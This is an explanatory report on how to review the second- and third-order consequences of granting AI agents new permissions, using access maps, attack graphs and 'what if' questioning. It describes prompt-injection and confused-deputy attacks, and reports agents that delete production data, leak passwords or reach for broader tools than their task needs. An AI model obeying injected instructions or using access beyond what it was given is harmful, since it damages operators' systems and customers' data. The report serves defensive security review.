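# Second- and third-order consequences of expanded AI agent permissions: repeated "what if" questioning as a safety method

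## Permissions, reach and the order of a consequence

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over many steps. People who deploy an agent give it permission to do things such as read a mailbox, query a database or change a program. A single permission often lets the agent affect far more than the permission's name suggests, because whatever the agent reads or changes may trigger other systems, contain passwords to them or supply information to other agents.

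"What if" questioning, a safety method about fifty years older than AI agents, is a way to look for second- and third-order effects before anyone grants a permission. A few people who know the systems ask what would happen if the agent used the proposed permission wrongly, or in a way nobody had in mind. They then ask the same question about each answer. If a chain of answers ends in something they cannot accept, they change the access.

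### Agents, tools and credentials

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States distinguish agents from systems that only produce text or images. An agent combines a language model with tools, outside data sources, a memory and some way of planning, and is designed to run without continuous human intervention. The person in charge may state only a goal, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and the agent works out the steps.

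A tool is a function, program or service that an agent can call to read or change something. Examples include a search engine, a calendar and a command that deletes a file. The model usually chooses which tool to call. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, treats tools as "model-controlled", and that an agent may compose requests whose contents the user never inspects.

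This makes permissions harder to judge for an agent than for a conventional program, whose steps a programmer has fixed in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from a set of records. It can process the records locally or use a hosted service, whose operator then also receives the records. The user asked for a report and may not have thought about either route.

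To use most tools, an agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of authority. The system checks the credential but does not check the purpose of the request. Each credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources for which it is valid. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how wide a scope can be, using the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep shared code in repositories. The assistant needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues of one repository. If the user has signed in with an older type of token and its general repository scope, the assistant has roughly 40 tools at its disposal, including 16 that can change things, and they work in all of the user's repositories. A narrower token is available, but the next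 task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository, so the broad token is more convenient.

### Intended access, granted access and reach

People tend to use "access" for two different things, and the GitHub case contains both. Intended access is what the people who grant a permission mean the agent to be able to do, here to read the issues of one repository. Granted access is what the agent's tools and credentials directly allow, here the 40 tools in every repository. Reach is broader than either and covers everything the agent can affect, directly or through other systems, agents and people.

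For example, suppose someone lets an agent into their email inbox to sort messages and draft replies. The intended access is sorting and drafting, but the granted access covers every message in the account, including password-reset emails from banks and shops. An agent that can also open web pages can request a reset email, follow the link and choose a new password, so its reach includes every account whose password can be reset by email. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, told Tom's Guide, in *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, that inbox access is "practically giving it the keys to your digital life". His company sells protection against this kind of problem, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes the same weakness in its advice on hacked accounts. It warns that criminals set up forwarding rules in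 victims' mailboxes because copies of the emails are enough to let them reset passwords. An agent would therefore need permission only to read the emails, not to send or delete them, to reset passwords this way.

Some accounts are still out of reach, such as one at a bank that also requires a code from the customer's phone. This requirement is a safeguard, meaning anything that stops a chain of consequences or limits its harm.

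Parkinson and colleagues use a similar term, "effective authority", for all the operations on resources that an agent can bring about at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server within its range. Reach as defined here is wider because it also includes effects that pass through people and other agents. Reach concerns what could happen, so an agent that has never reset a password in a year of work has the same reach as on its first day. Zhou and Zhang similarly demand that anyone who tests agents examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour they observed.

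Across computing, people and programs often have more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's own analysis of cloud systems, in which the accounts of people and programs used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had more privileges than necessary. Neither figure is specific to agents, but both describe the kind of environment into which organisations now put them.

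### A support agent and three orders of consequence

A hypothetical company has a support agent that reads customer tickets, which outsiders write, and a read-only copy of the customer database. The company now wants to let the agent merge code changes into the support website's repository (make them part of the shared code) so that it can correct help pages and small faults by itself. Every merge triggers a deployment job, an automatic program that puts the new version of the website online. The job holds a cloud token whose scope includes deleting the production database, the live database the business runs on, and its backups. The repository also contains a price file that a second agent, the billing agent, reads before it charges customers.

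The intended access is the correction of help pages. The granted access is the merging of any change to any file in the repository. To describe the rest of the reach it helps to count steps. The order of a consequence is the number of causal links between the new permission and the consequence. Merging is the act that the permission allows, so the count begins with what a merge brings about:

- First order: the deployment job runs.
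- Second order: code from the merge, which the job executes, can use the job's cloud token.
- Third order: that code deletes the production database and its backups.

A different chain starts with the price file. The billing agent reads a wrong price (first order), customers pay the wrong amount (second order), and they write to complain (third order), which creates new tickets for the support agent.

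The order of a consequence indicates how many separate facts a reviewer has to know to foresee it. The person who approves the merge permission probably knows that merges start deployments, but it is much less certain that they know the scope of the deployment job's token. The order does not measure severity. In one chain the third-order consequence is a few angry messages, and in the other it is the loss of the company's data. The order does not measure delay either. The database could be gone minutes after the merge, whereas a billing agent that charges once a month may not open the price file for weeks, although that is only one link away. The exact number also depends on how finely one divides a chain, so reviewers should count consistently.

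### Three questions at every step

A conventional permission review follows the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program holds only the permissions its task requires. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that this is insufficient for agents. Each permission in a chain can look harmless while the combination is dangerous, and reviewers who check permissions one by one will miss the danger. Reviewers who follow chains therefore ask at every step what the agent could reach, what it could change, and what it could enable others to do.

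The question about reach covers the systems, data and credentials the agent can reach at that step, even if it only reads them. The question about change covers whatever it could write, delete, start or stop. The question about others is the easiest to overlook, because the agent itself need not do anything forbidden. Parisel gives the example of an agent that cannot access sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. He also counts the actions of other agents that the first one can influence, for instance by writing to a file they read, as the support agent can with the price file. He presents this as a deliberately cautious screen for exposure and does not claim that every such path gives real control over the other agent.

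"Others" includes people with bad intentions. Customer tickets are untrusted input, meaning text or data from people outside the organisation that the agent reads and may act on. A stranger who cannot merge code into the company's website can still write a ticket, and a cleverly written one may get the agent to merge something for them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) credits it to Hardy (1988) and describes it as outsiders tricking an agent into misusing its valid credentials. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies illustrate it with an invented procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

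A single chain of consequences can also involve all three questions. The support agent can read customer records, and the new permission lets it change what appears on a public website. If it pastes a customer's details into a help page as a worked example, it enables any visitor to read them. The agent's access to the database is still read-only, but that does not prevent the disclosure.

### Where the method comes from

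Engineers in the petroleum and chemical industries were asking "what if" about their plants by the late 1960s. In *Application of HAZOP and What-If Safety Review*, Nolan (1994) mentions the oil company SOHIO around 1967 and explains that fewer records survive than for HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, because firms mostly asked the questions aloud. Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP in Britain in the same decade as a more formal procedure that alters one operating condition of a plant at a time and examines the results. A later variant, SWIFT, combines free questioning with a prepared checklist. According to *SWIFT*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page on ASEMS Online, it was first used in the chemical process industry as an efficient alternative to HAZOP. For agents, the most important advantage Nolan lists for a what-if review is that the team can follow one failure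 after another to the final outcome.

The practice of counting orders of consequence comes from futures research. In 1971 Jerome Glenn, then a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education, devised the futures wheel, a diagram with an event or decision in the middle, its primary consequences in a ring around it, and secondary and tertiary consequences in further rings. It was first published in spring 1972. In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2021) admits that the diagram can blur the timing and probability of consequences, and he warns against treating possible consequences as a forecast. The wheel also has no set place for safeguards. What-if teams in industry record these on a log sheet, a table that lists them beside each question, along with the consequences and the team's recommendation. The method for agents needs both the wheel's rings and the engineers' log sheet.

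### Why a new permission needs a review when nobody is attacking

The NCSC advises organisations to consider what would happen if an agent got its task wrong, did more than they intended, or was manipulated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Only manipulation requires an attacker, so asking these questions is more than a defence against hackers. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. The agencies add that agents may also combine tools in unforeseen sequences and so turn a minor error into a major one.

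The support agent could cause harm in the same way, without anyone intending it. A customer writes that the website shows an outdated price. The agent checks, finds that the customer seems to be right, and updates the price file. But the price it enters is a discounted one that applied only to this customer. The billing agent reads the file and charges everyone that price. Each system has worked as designed, and a search for intruders would find none.

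Those cases are hypothetical, but there is some measured evidence that agents do not always keep to the least access a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. A reviewer therefore cannot count on an agent to leave unneeded access unused, although choosing the stronger tool is not harmful in itself.

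The review should happen whenever the system changes. Nolan tells plant operators to update a what-if report whenever the plant or its procedures change, and according to ASEMS Online, many SWIFT studies examine a proposed change. In the invented procurement example, the company evaluated the agent's permissions only at first deployment, although other agents came to rely on its output over time.

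A new permission also changes the significance of the old ones. Parkinson and colleagues discuss a combination nicknamed the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. They stress that the danger lies in holding all three together, not in any single call. The support agent already had private data in its copy of the customer database and untrusted content in the tickets, but it could not publish anything. Permission to merge code into a public website lets it do so. A reviewer who looked at that permission alone would see an agent that can fix help pages and miss the combination.

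## Mapping what an agent can reach

An access map is a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows. The nodes are systems, data stores, credentials, agents and groups of people, and an arrow runs from A to B wherever A can affect B. The map shows the several chains that start from the right to merge code, which a list of permissions records as a single line. A reviewer draws the map, follows the arrows outwards from the agent to find everything it can reach, then adds the proposed permission and searches again. Anything found only in the second search is what the permission adds to the agent's reach.

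Recent research on agents uses similar graphs. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an arrow means that one party may access or influence another, and the agent is a node like any other. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation among agents, describes work that defines the "blast radius" of a user or program as all the resources it can access in a permission graph.

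### Drawing the nodes and arrows

The easiest place to begin is the agent's list of tools. For each tool, the reviewer notes what it can change, and then finds out which programs react to that change and who reads the result. If a program reacts, the reviewer looks up its credentials and the scope of each one. Four kinds of arrow from A to B cover most of what turns up:

- A writes to B, as the agent does to the repository once it can merge.
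- A triggers B, as a merge in the repository triggers the deployment job.
- A holds a credential for B. It helps to give the credential its own node, because several programs may hold the same one.
- B reads A, as the billing agent reads the price file.

When the billing agent reads the price file, the arrow has to run from the file to the agent, because the file affects the agent. This arrow is easy to draw backwards because people say that the agent accesses the file.

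Permission lists usually omit the reading arrows because they record authority, not the movement of information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one for who has passed authority to whom and one for where content came from and where it can go. A tool belongs in both, since the agent needs authority to call it and then takes in whatever text it returns. Many chains switch between the two graphs, so a reviewer who draws only one will miss part of those chains. For a review, both graphs can go in a single drawing if each arrow is labeled as authority or information.

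Tool descriptions are a weak basis for drawing arrows on the map. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may come from independent developers, and that no central authority verifies that their names and descriptions cover their effects. Inspecting the program itself is better. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present a toolkit that looks for risky patterns in the code of an MCP server (the program that offers the tools), then runs the server in an isolated environment to watch what it does. A reviewer who is unsure whether an arrow exists should include it until someone has checked.

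### Searching from the agent

Breadth-first search finds every node that the arrows lead to, nearest nodes first:

1. Write down the agent, at depth 0.
2. Take the earliest node on the list whose arrows nobody has followed yet. Add every node those arrows lead to, one level deeper, unless it is already on the list.
3. Repeat until no unfollowed arrows remain.

The search takes time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows, so a computer can search a map of thousands of nodes in moments. The search never lists a node twice, so it ends even if the map contains a loop. The depth recorded for each node is the length of the shortest chain from the agent to that node.

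Before the grant, the support agent reads tickets and a copy of the customer database. Both arrows point into the agent and none points out, so the search ends at once with the agent alone. The merge permission adds a single arrow, from the agent to the repository. The search then goes on to find eight more nodes:

| Depth | Node | Arrow that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website repository | The agent writes to it |
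| 2 | Deployment job | A merge in the repository triggers it |
| 2 | Price file | A merge in the repository can rewrite it |
| 3 | Cloud token | The deployment job holds it |
| 3 | Billing agent | It reads the price file |
| 4 | Production database | The cloud token is valid for deleting it |
| 4 | Backups | The cloud token is valid for deleting them |
| 4 | Customer charges | The billing agent sets them |

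Seven of the eight arrows in the table existed before anyone proposed the grant. The company had accepted each of them for some other purpose, such as letting the job deploy new versions of the site. They became relevant to the support agent only when the new arrow connected it to them. On other maps, a grant may add no nodes but shorten the chain to one the agent could already reach, so the reviewer should compare the depth of each node as well as the list of reachable nodes.

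Depth is close to the order of a consequence, but not identical. Order starts from what a merge causes, so deleting the database is a third-order consequence although the database is at depth 4. On the price branch, depth exceeds order by two, because the map gives the price file its own node even though changing that file is part of the merge.

The map still lacks the people who write tickets. The agent reads their text and is affected by it, so the map needs an arrow from ticket authors to the agent. A search starting from ticket authors finds only the agent before the grant, but nine nodes after it, with the agent at depth 1 and the other eight at depths 2 to 5. A path now runs from these outsiders to the production database, its backups and every customer's bill, although nobody gave them any permission. The map doesn't rule out a ticket steering the agent that far, but it doesn't show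 how likely that is.

Reviewers can also start from the thing they most want to protect and follow the arrows backwards. From the backups, the arrows lead back through the token, the job, the repository and the agent to the ticket authors. This is the quicker way to find out who could delete the backups.

If one agent can send requests to another, an outsider who can reach only the first may be able to use the second's tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a phone with one agent for text messages and another for system settings. The user asks the message agent to read a new text, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, a messaging app. The message agent cannot uninstall anything, but it can forward the request. The paper's defence builds a graph while the agents run, adding an arrow for each interaction.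 An access map drawn before a permission is granted has to include the arrow between the two agents even if they have never exchanged a message.

### A permission that made correct code wrong

Outsiders could influence what trusted programs did long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could store statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that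 directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy's diagnosis applies to any review of a new permission. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. To notice the problem, someone would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the licence, and no way to specify which one applied to a particular write.

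The support agent would be in the same position, but it is harder to examine than the compiler. The compiler took a file name from the customer at one known point in its code, whereas a language model takes in tickets, database records and the company's instructions as one stream of text, any part of which may influence any tool call. The map should therefore show every arrow into an agent as connected to every arrow out of it, unless something outside the model separates them.

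Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file and used another, supplied by the customer, for the debugging output. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so the attempt would have failed. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, which the operating system at Tymshare did not do for the compiler.

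### When the arrows themselves can change

Breadth-first search always ends because the map does not change while the reviewer searches it. An agent that can create accounts, issue tokens or install tools can add arrows to the map later. The reviewer would then want to know which maps could ever arise, which is a much harder problem.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed how hard it is to determine where a right can spread. They describe a system as a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table by adding or removing rights and by creating or destroying users and objects. Each command may first test whether certain rights are present. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given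 right into a cell where it was not before. They write that a user about to give away a right should at least be able to tell whether it could leak further, to people who should not have it, and they call this the "minimum tolerable situation".

Their main theorem is that the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A chain of users, each owning the next, represents the tape. Rights represent the symbols and the machine's state, and each command carries out one of the machine's moves. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can predict whether every Turing machine will reach its final state, none can decide safety for all systems.

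Creating new users gives the simulated Turing machine its endless tape. Without commands that create anything, the question becomes decidable, but Harrison and colleagues show that it is still as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, so the time needed probably grows exponentially. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one elementary change, though they admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the paper, one in a proof about those single-change systems, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, but the main theorem still holds.

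Harrison and colleagues stress that their result leaves individual systems, and even whole classes of systems, open to analysis, so a particular company's agents may still be possible to analyse. For agents, the result means that no product can certify every possible arrangement of tools and credentials. A search of today's map that finds no problems also doesn't cover an agent that can change the map. The support agent may be able to do so, because the code it merges can use the cloud token. If that token's scope includes creating new credentials, the agent could add nodes to the eight in the table.

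To get a useful answer about whether a right could spread, Harrison and colleagues also suggest first deleting from the table the people who could pass it on but are trusted not to. Otherwise every system looks unsafe, because an administrator can always hand out rights. A company can reasonably delete its administrators, but deleting the agent too would assume the good behaviour that the review is supposed to examine.

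The take-grant model restricts how rights can change, which makes it easy to decide whether a right can spread. The arrows in its graph are labelled with rights, and two of those rights govern how the others spread. If A has the right to take from B, A can acquire any right that B holds. If A has the right to grant to B, A can give B any right that A holds. Two further rules let a party create a new node and drop rights it holds. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* that under these rules, the time needed to decide whether a right can spread grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, even though the parties can create any number of new nodes.

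Suppose that a planning agent may take rights from the billing agent, and that no arrow leads the other way. Even under these few rules, the billing agent can obtain the planner's rights if the two cooperate. The billing agent first creates a credential vault that it fully controls. The planner takes from the billing agent the right to grant to the vault, then deposits one of its own rights there. The billing agent then takes that right out. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules may interact in extremely complex ways, which are often overlooked in informal arguments.

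The lesson for agents is to restrict how their permissions can change. If an agent can gain access only through a few fixed operations, it is possible to work out exactly what it could reach in the future, but this may not be possible if it can run arbitrary scripts against an account that issues credentials. Few real systems fit the take-grant rules exactly, so most companies will have to search the map again after every change to tools or credentials. Some of these changes happen without the user's knowledge or approval. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) observes that almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers switch on new tools while running. If a server's operator adds a tool that deletes repositories, connected agents gain it automatically.

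The original take-grant model also covered only authority. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979) added rules for cases where someone obtains information without obtaining the right to read it, usually because someone else makes a copy. The customer's details on a public help page are such a copy, since visitors can read them without gaining any right over the database.

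### Attack graphs

Security engineers use attack graphs to work out how an intruder could advance through a network. These graphs can show that a step requires several conditions at once, whereas a breadth-first search of the simple access map treats each arrow as sufficient by itself. For example, if a second person has to approve each deployment, an agent that merges code can reach the cloud token only if that person approves.

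MulVAL, a widely used attack-graph generator, handles this with rules of the form "this holds if all of these hold". In the example, one rule might be that someone can delete the backups if they can merge code, a merge triggers the job, and the job's token is valid for deleting backups. The program applies its rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. The rules cannot create new objects, so the process always ends, and according to *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) its running time grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate with the size of the system. *ATAG* (2025) adds rules to MulVAL for applications built from AI agents. Anyone who keeps the facts current can rerun such a program whenever a credential changes, but it cannot find a step that no rule covers.

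In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) built graphs of five popular open-source programming agents from their code and configuration, and marked known weaknesses and built-in defences on them. They searched the graphs for paths from places where outside input enters to operations that could do damage, then ran each agent in realistic conversations to test whether the paths worked. They found an average of 14 paths per agent, and 62.86% of the paths led to a vulnerability they could trigger, 44 in total. More than a third of the paths failed this test, so a path on a map is a reason to investigate but does not prove that harm can happen. The figures do not show how many working paths the graphs missed.

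### Tools that are safe alone and dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains how an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably distinguish a stranger's instructions from their operator's. An attacker can therefore plant text that instructs the agent to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

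Willison blames the combining of tools from different sources, which MCP encourages. A vendor can close a leak in its own product but can't control what a user connects to it. He adds that the ways to send data out are almost limitless, since any tool that can load an image from a web address can put stolen text into the address. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He considers that rate a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying.

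None of the support agent's tools, including the new one that merges code, sends messages to the public. The agent can reach the public only indirectly, when the deployment job puts the merged page online. The eight nodes in the table leave out this path because they map what the agent could damage. To find the leak, the reviewer has to add the public website and its visitors to the map.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

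- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously and requires at least human supervision or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's external communication because it includes changing things, so the rule covers attackers who want to delete data as well as those who want to steal it. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For instance, it could browse the internet first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

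Before the grant, the support agent has properties A and B. Permission to merge adds C. The company might try to comply with the rule by removing the agent's copy of the customer database, leaving only A and C in the agent's own list of tools. But the agent's merges would still trigger a job whose token can delete the production database, which is a sensitive system. The agent would still have all three properties, with B now at depth 4. The reviewer therefore gets the right answer only by applying the rule to the whole map.

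Meta states that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and harmful combinations of tools do occur without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with tools to list events, change events and send email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. Each tool works as designed, but the agent's email to the user's colleagues discloses the reason for the change.

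Doshi and colleagues also show how to search for such sequences. They wrote a formal model of the tools, with labels for private and untrusted data, and had a program check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without restrictions, the program quickly found sequences that put private data in an external email. With restrictions on data flow, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. They tested a small formal model, not an agent in use, and the method depends on someone assigning the labels correctly.

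### How much excess access deployed systems hold

Surveys of permissions indicate how many arrows a typical map would have. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) examined 1,069 applications for Microsoft 365, which together requested more than 300 distinct permissions. Several applications from the public marketplace requested more than 20 each. Applications installed in a working organisation tended to request fewer, probably in part because administrators had filtered them. The applications that requested the most permissions also requested the rarer ones, which a reviewer is least likely to know.

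Agents often receive tools in bulk. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that GitHub's official MCP server offers over 90 tools, including some that delete files or the logs of automated jobs, and that most programs connecting to such servers give users no easy way to select a safe subset. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. It also reports that servers request more permissions as they gain features and keep those permissions when features disappear. A map drawn at deployment therefore tends to understate the agent's access a year later.

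The map should also include arrows for access the task does not require, because agents do not reliably leave such access unused. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), many agents moved quickly to broader tools after a narrower one failed, so an agent may use access it normally ignores when something breaks. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models preferred tools that required fewer inputs, even under ordinary conditions with no attacker involved. It also found that when a request concerned several items, models chose a tool with access to all of them instead of using a narrow tool several times.

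These figures count permissions or choices of tools, not reach. In the example, a single permission leads to eight nodes. A company that halves the number of its agents' permissions may leave their reach unchanged if it keeps the ones that lead furthest.

### What the map leaves out

The most common omission from such a map is probably an arrow. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared what people approve when a programming agent asks permission with what then happens. In one case, the agent asked to install a software project's packages. The approval record named the command correctly, but the installation also ran one of the project's scripts and wrote a file, neither of which the record mentioned. In 40 of 111 cases, the record omitted at least one kind of effect that the researchers then observed. General knowledge of what such commands do reduced that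 number to 17, and the project's configuration files reduced it to 13.

The cases were chosen to cover particular mechanisms, so 40 in 111 is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday work. The decline to 13 is more useful, because it shows that a reviewer could have found most of the missing effects by reading before anything ran. Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the effects of 17 other workflows. They got the exact set right in 13, compared with 9 when they relied on the command alone. Even a careful reader of configuration files will miss some arrows.

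Inferences are harder to map. An agent may use data it is allowed to read to work out something it has no permission to look up. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, the co-founder of a company that sells security for such systems imagines a shop's AI sales assistant that has no access to personal details. When asked which customers are likely to cancel, it combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories into a list of identifiable people. The map would miss this because it has a node for each data store but none for facts that can be inferred by combining them. A reviewer can add a node for a harmful inference, such as "this customer is in financial difficulty", with arrows from the data that would support it, but only if someone has thought of that inference.

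People who act on an agent's output are easy to forget because they don't appear in any list of permissions. In the example, the search before the grant found nothing beyond the agent. That can hardly be right for a support agent in daily use, since somebody must read what it writes. If employees issue refunds based on its ticket summaries, an arrow runs from the agent to those employees and another from them to the company's money. A ticket author could then have obtained a refund by getting a false claim into a summary, even before anyone proposed letting the agent merge code.

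## Assumptions about tools and credentials that need checking

An access assumption is a belief that a certain arrow on the access map is absent or blocked. An arrow may be missing because someone checked that one thing cannot affect another, or because nobody thought to check. If the company with the support agent wrongly believes that the deployment job's token can only deploy, it will draw no arrow from the token to the backups, and searching the map will not reveal the chain that ends at the backups. Reviewers should therefore write down each assumption as a claim that could be false, then try to disprove it.

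### Load-bearing assumptions

Any grant of access rests on more assumptions than anyone has time to test. Assumption-based planning, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, offers a way to choose which ones to test. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations, and deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true. It treats even an exact count of an enemy's tanks as an assumption, because the count comes from indirect measurement. The label "read-only" beside a tool on a settings page should be treated as an assumption too.

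*Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. Dewar's later book of the same name calls such assumptions load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, but its plan would have been the same if it fought alone, so this assumption was not important in this sense. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plan was in serious trouble without them. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. Reviewers should start with assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. "The agent merges only on weekdays" is not load-bearing, since a bad merge does the same damage on any day, but "The job's token cannot delete the backups" is, because if it is false the agent could delete them.

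Dewar's method produces signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption is weakening, such as an alert that someone has widened the token's scope. A shaping action makes the assumption less likely to fail, for instance by replacing the token with a narrower one. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as keeping a copy of the data in an account the token cannot access.

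Most assumptions about access concern the present, so a reviewer can often test one in an afternoon. The Army's planners were looking up to 30 years ahead and could do little more than monitor many of their assumptions.

### What tokens and tools can do

A token's scope depends on what its creator selected, or failed to notice, when creating it, though people tend to assume that a token can do only what its name suggests. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, who had created a token to manage web domains and did not learn that it could delete production data until an agent used it to do so. The hosting provider, Railway, offers narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes in Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the process for creating a token did not make the right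 choice obvious.

To test a token, a reviewer should list its scope in the system that issued it, then use it to attempt something it should not be able to do, such as deleting an empty database created for the test. The list covers every operation but is easy to misread, so the attempt adds a clearer check, though of only one operation.

A read-only tool can still have side effects, though people commonly assume it has none. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. It found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and about a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as running database queries "safely" but ran any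 command it received and made the changes permanent.

The true rate may be lower. The researchers checked a sample of 400 real tools by hand and found that their program had wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 consistent ones. At that error rate, about a third of the flags in the full collection would be false, because consistent tools are much more common there than in the sample. The two examples come from cases the researchers inspected themselves.

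A reviewer can check a tool by running it in isolation, recording every network connection, and comparing the files and databases before and after the run. This shows only what the tool does with those particular inputs.

### Test environments

A company may believe that its test and production systems are separate when only their names differ. The same credential may work in both, or both may store their data on the same volume. Abdelwahab points out that a person knows the difference between production and staging (the copy used for rehearsals) even when the provider's interface treats them alike, but an agent often does not. The reviewer can try to read a harmless production record with the agent's test credential, which should fail. The reviewer should also check where each environment stores its data, since separate credentials do not help if the environments share a volume.

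Even with separate credentials, a test environment may have a path to real systems. It may download software packages, look up internet addresses or send email, and its configuration, copied from production, may still contain the address of the real payment service. To look for such paths, the reviewer tries each kind of connection from the test environment to an outside server that the company controls, then reads that server's log. This check should come before the others in this catalogue because several of them involve attempting a deletion.

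### Instructions and confirmation prompts

Many companies give an agent a written instruction never to delete anything and assume it will prevent deletions. The instruction can make a deletion less likely, but the system that receives the agent's request checks only the credential. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted as lifeof_jer. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions, despite past warnings.

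A person can test whether a restriction is enforced by making the forbidden request directly, with the agent's credential, against a disposable target. If the request succeeds, only the instruction was preventing the action, and the arrow belongs on the map. This is better than watching whether the agent obeys, which is a poor test because the agent may obey a hundred times and then stop.

People also expect a destructive call to ask for confirmation. With MCP tools, either the server or the host, the application the agent runs in, could ask. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of both. It estimates that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32 have no approval step by default. When a sample of destructive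 tools was paired with the 25 finished applications among the 41, 60.7% of the pairs would carry out a destructive call without anyone's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, judged from their documentation, lowered the figure to 47.5%.

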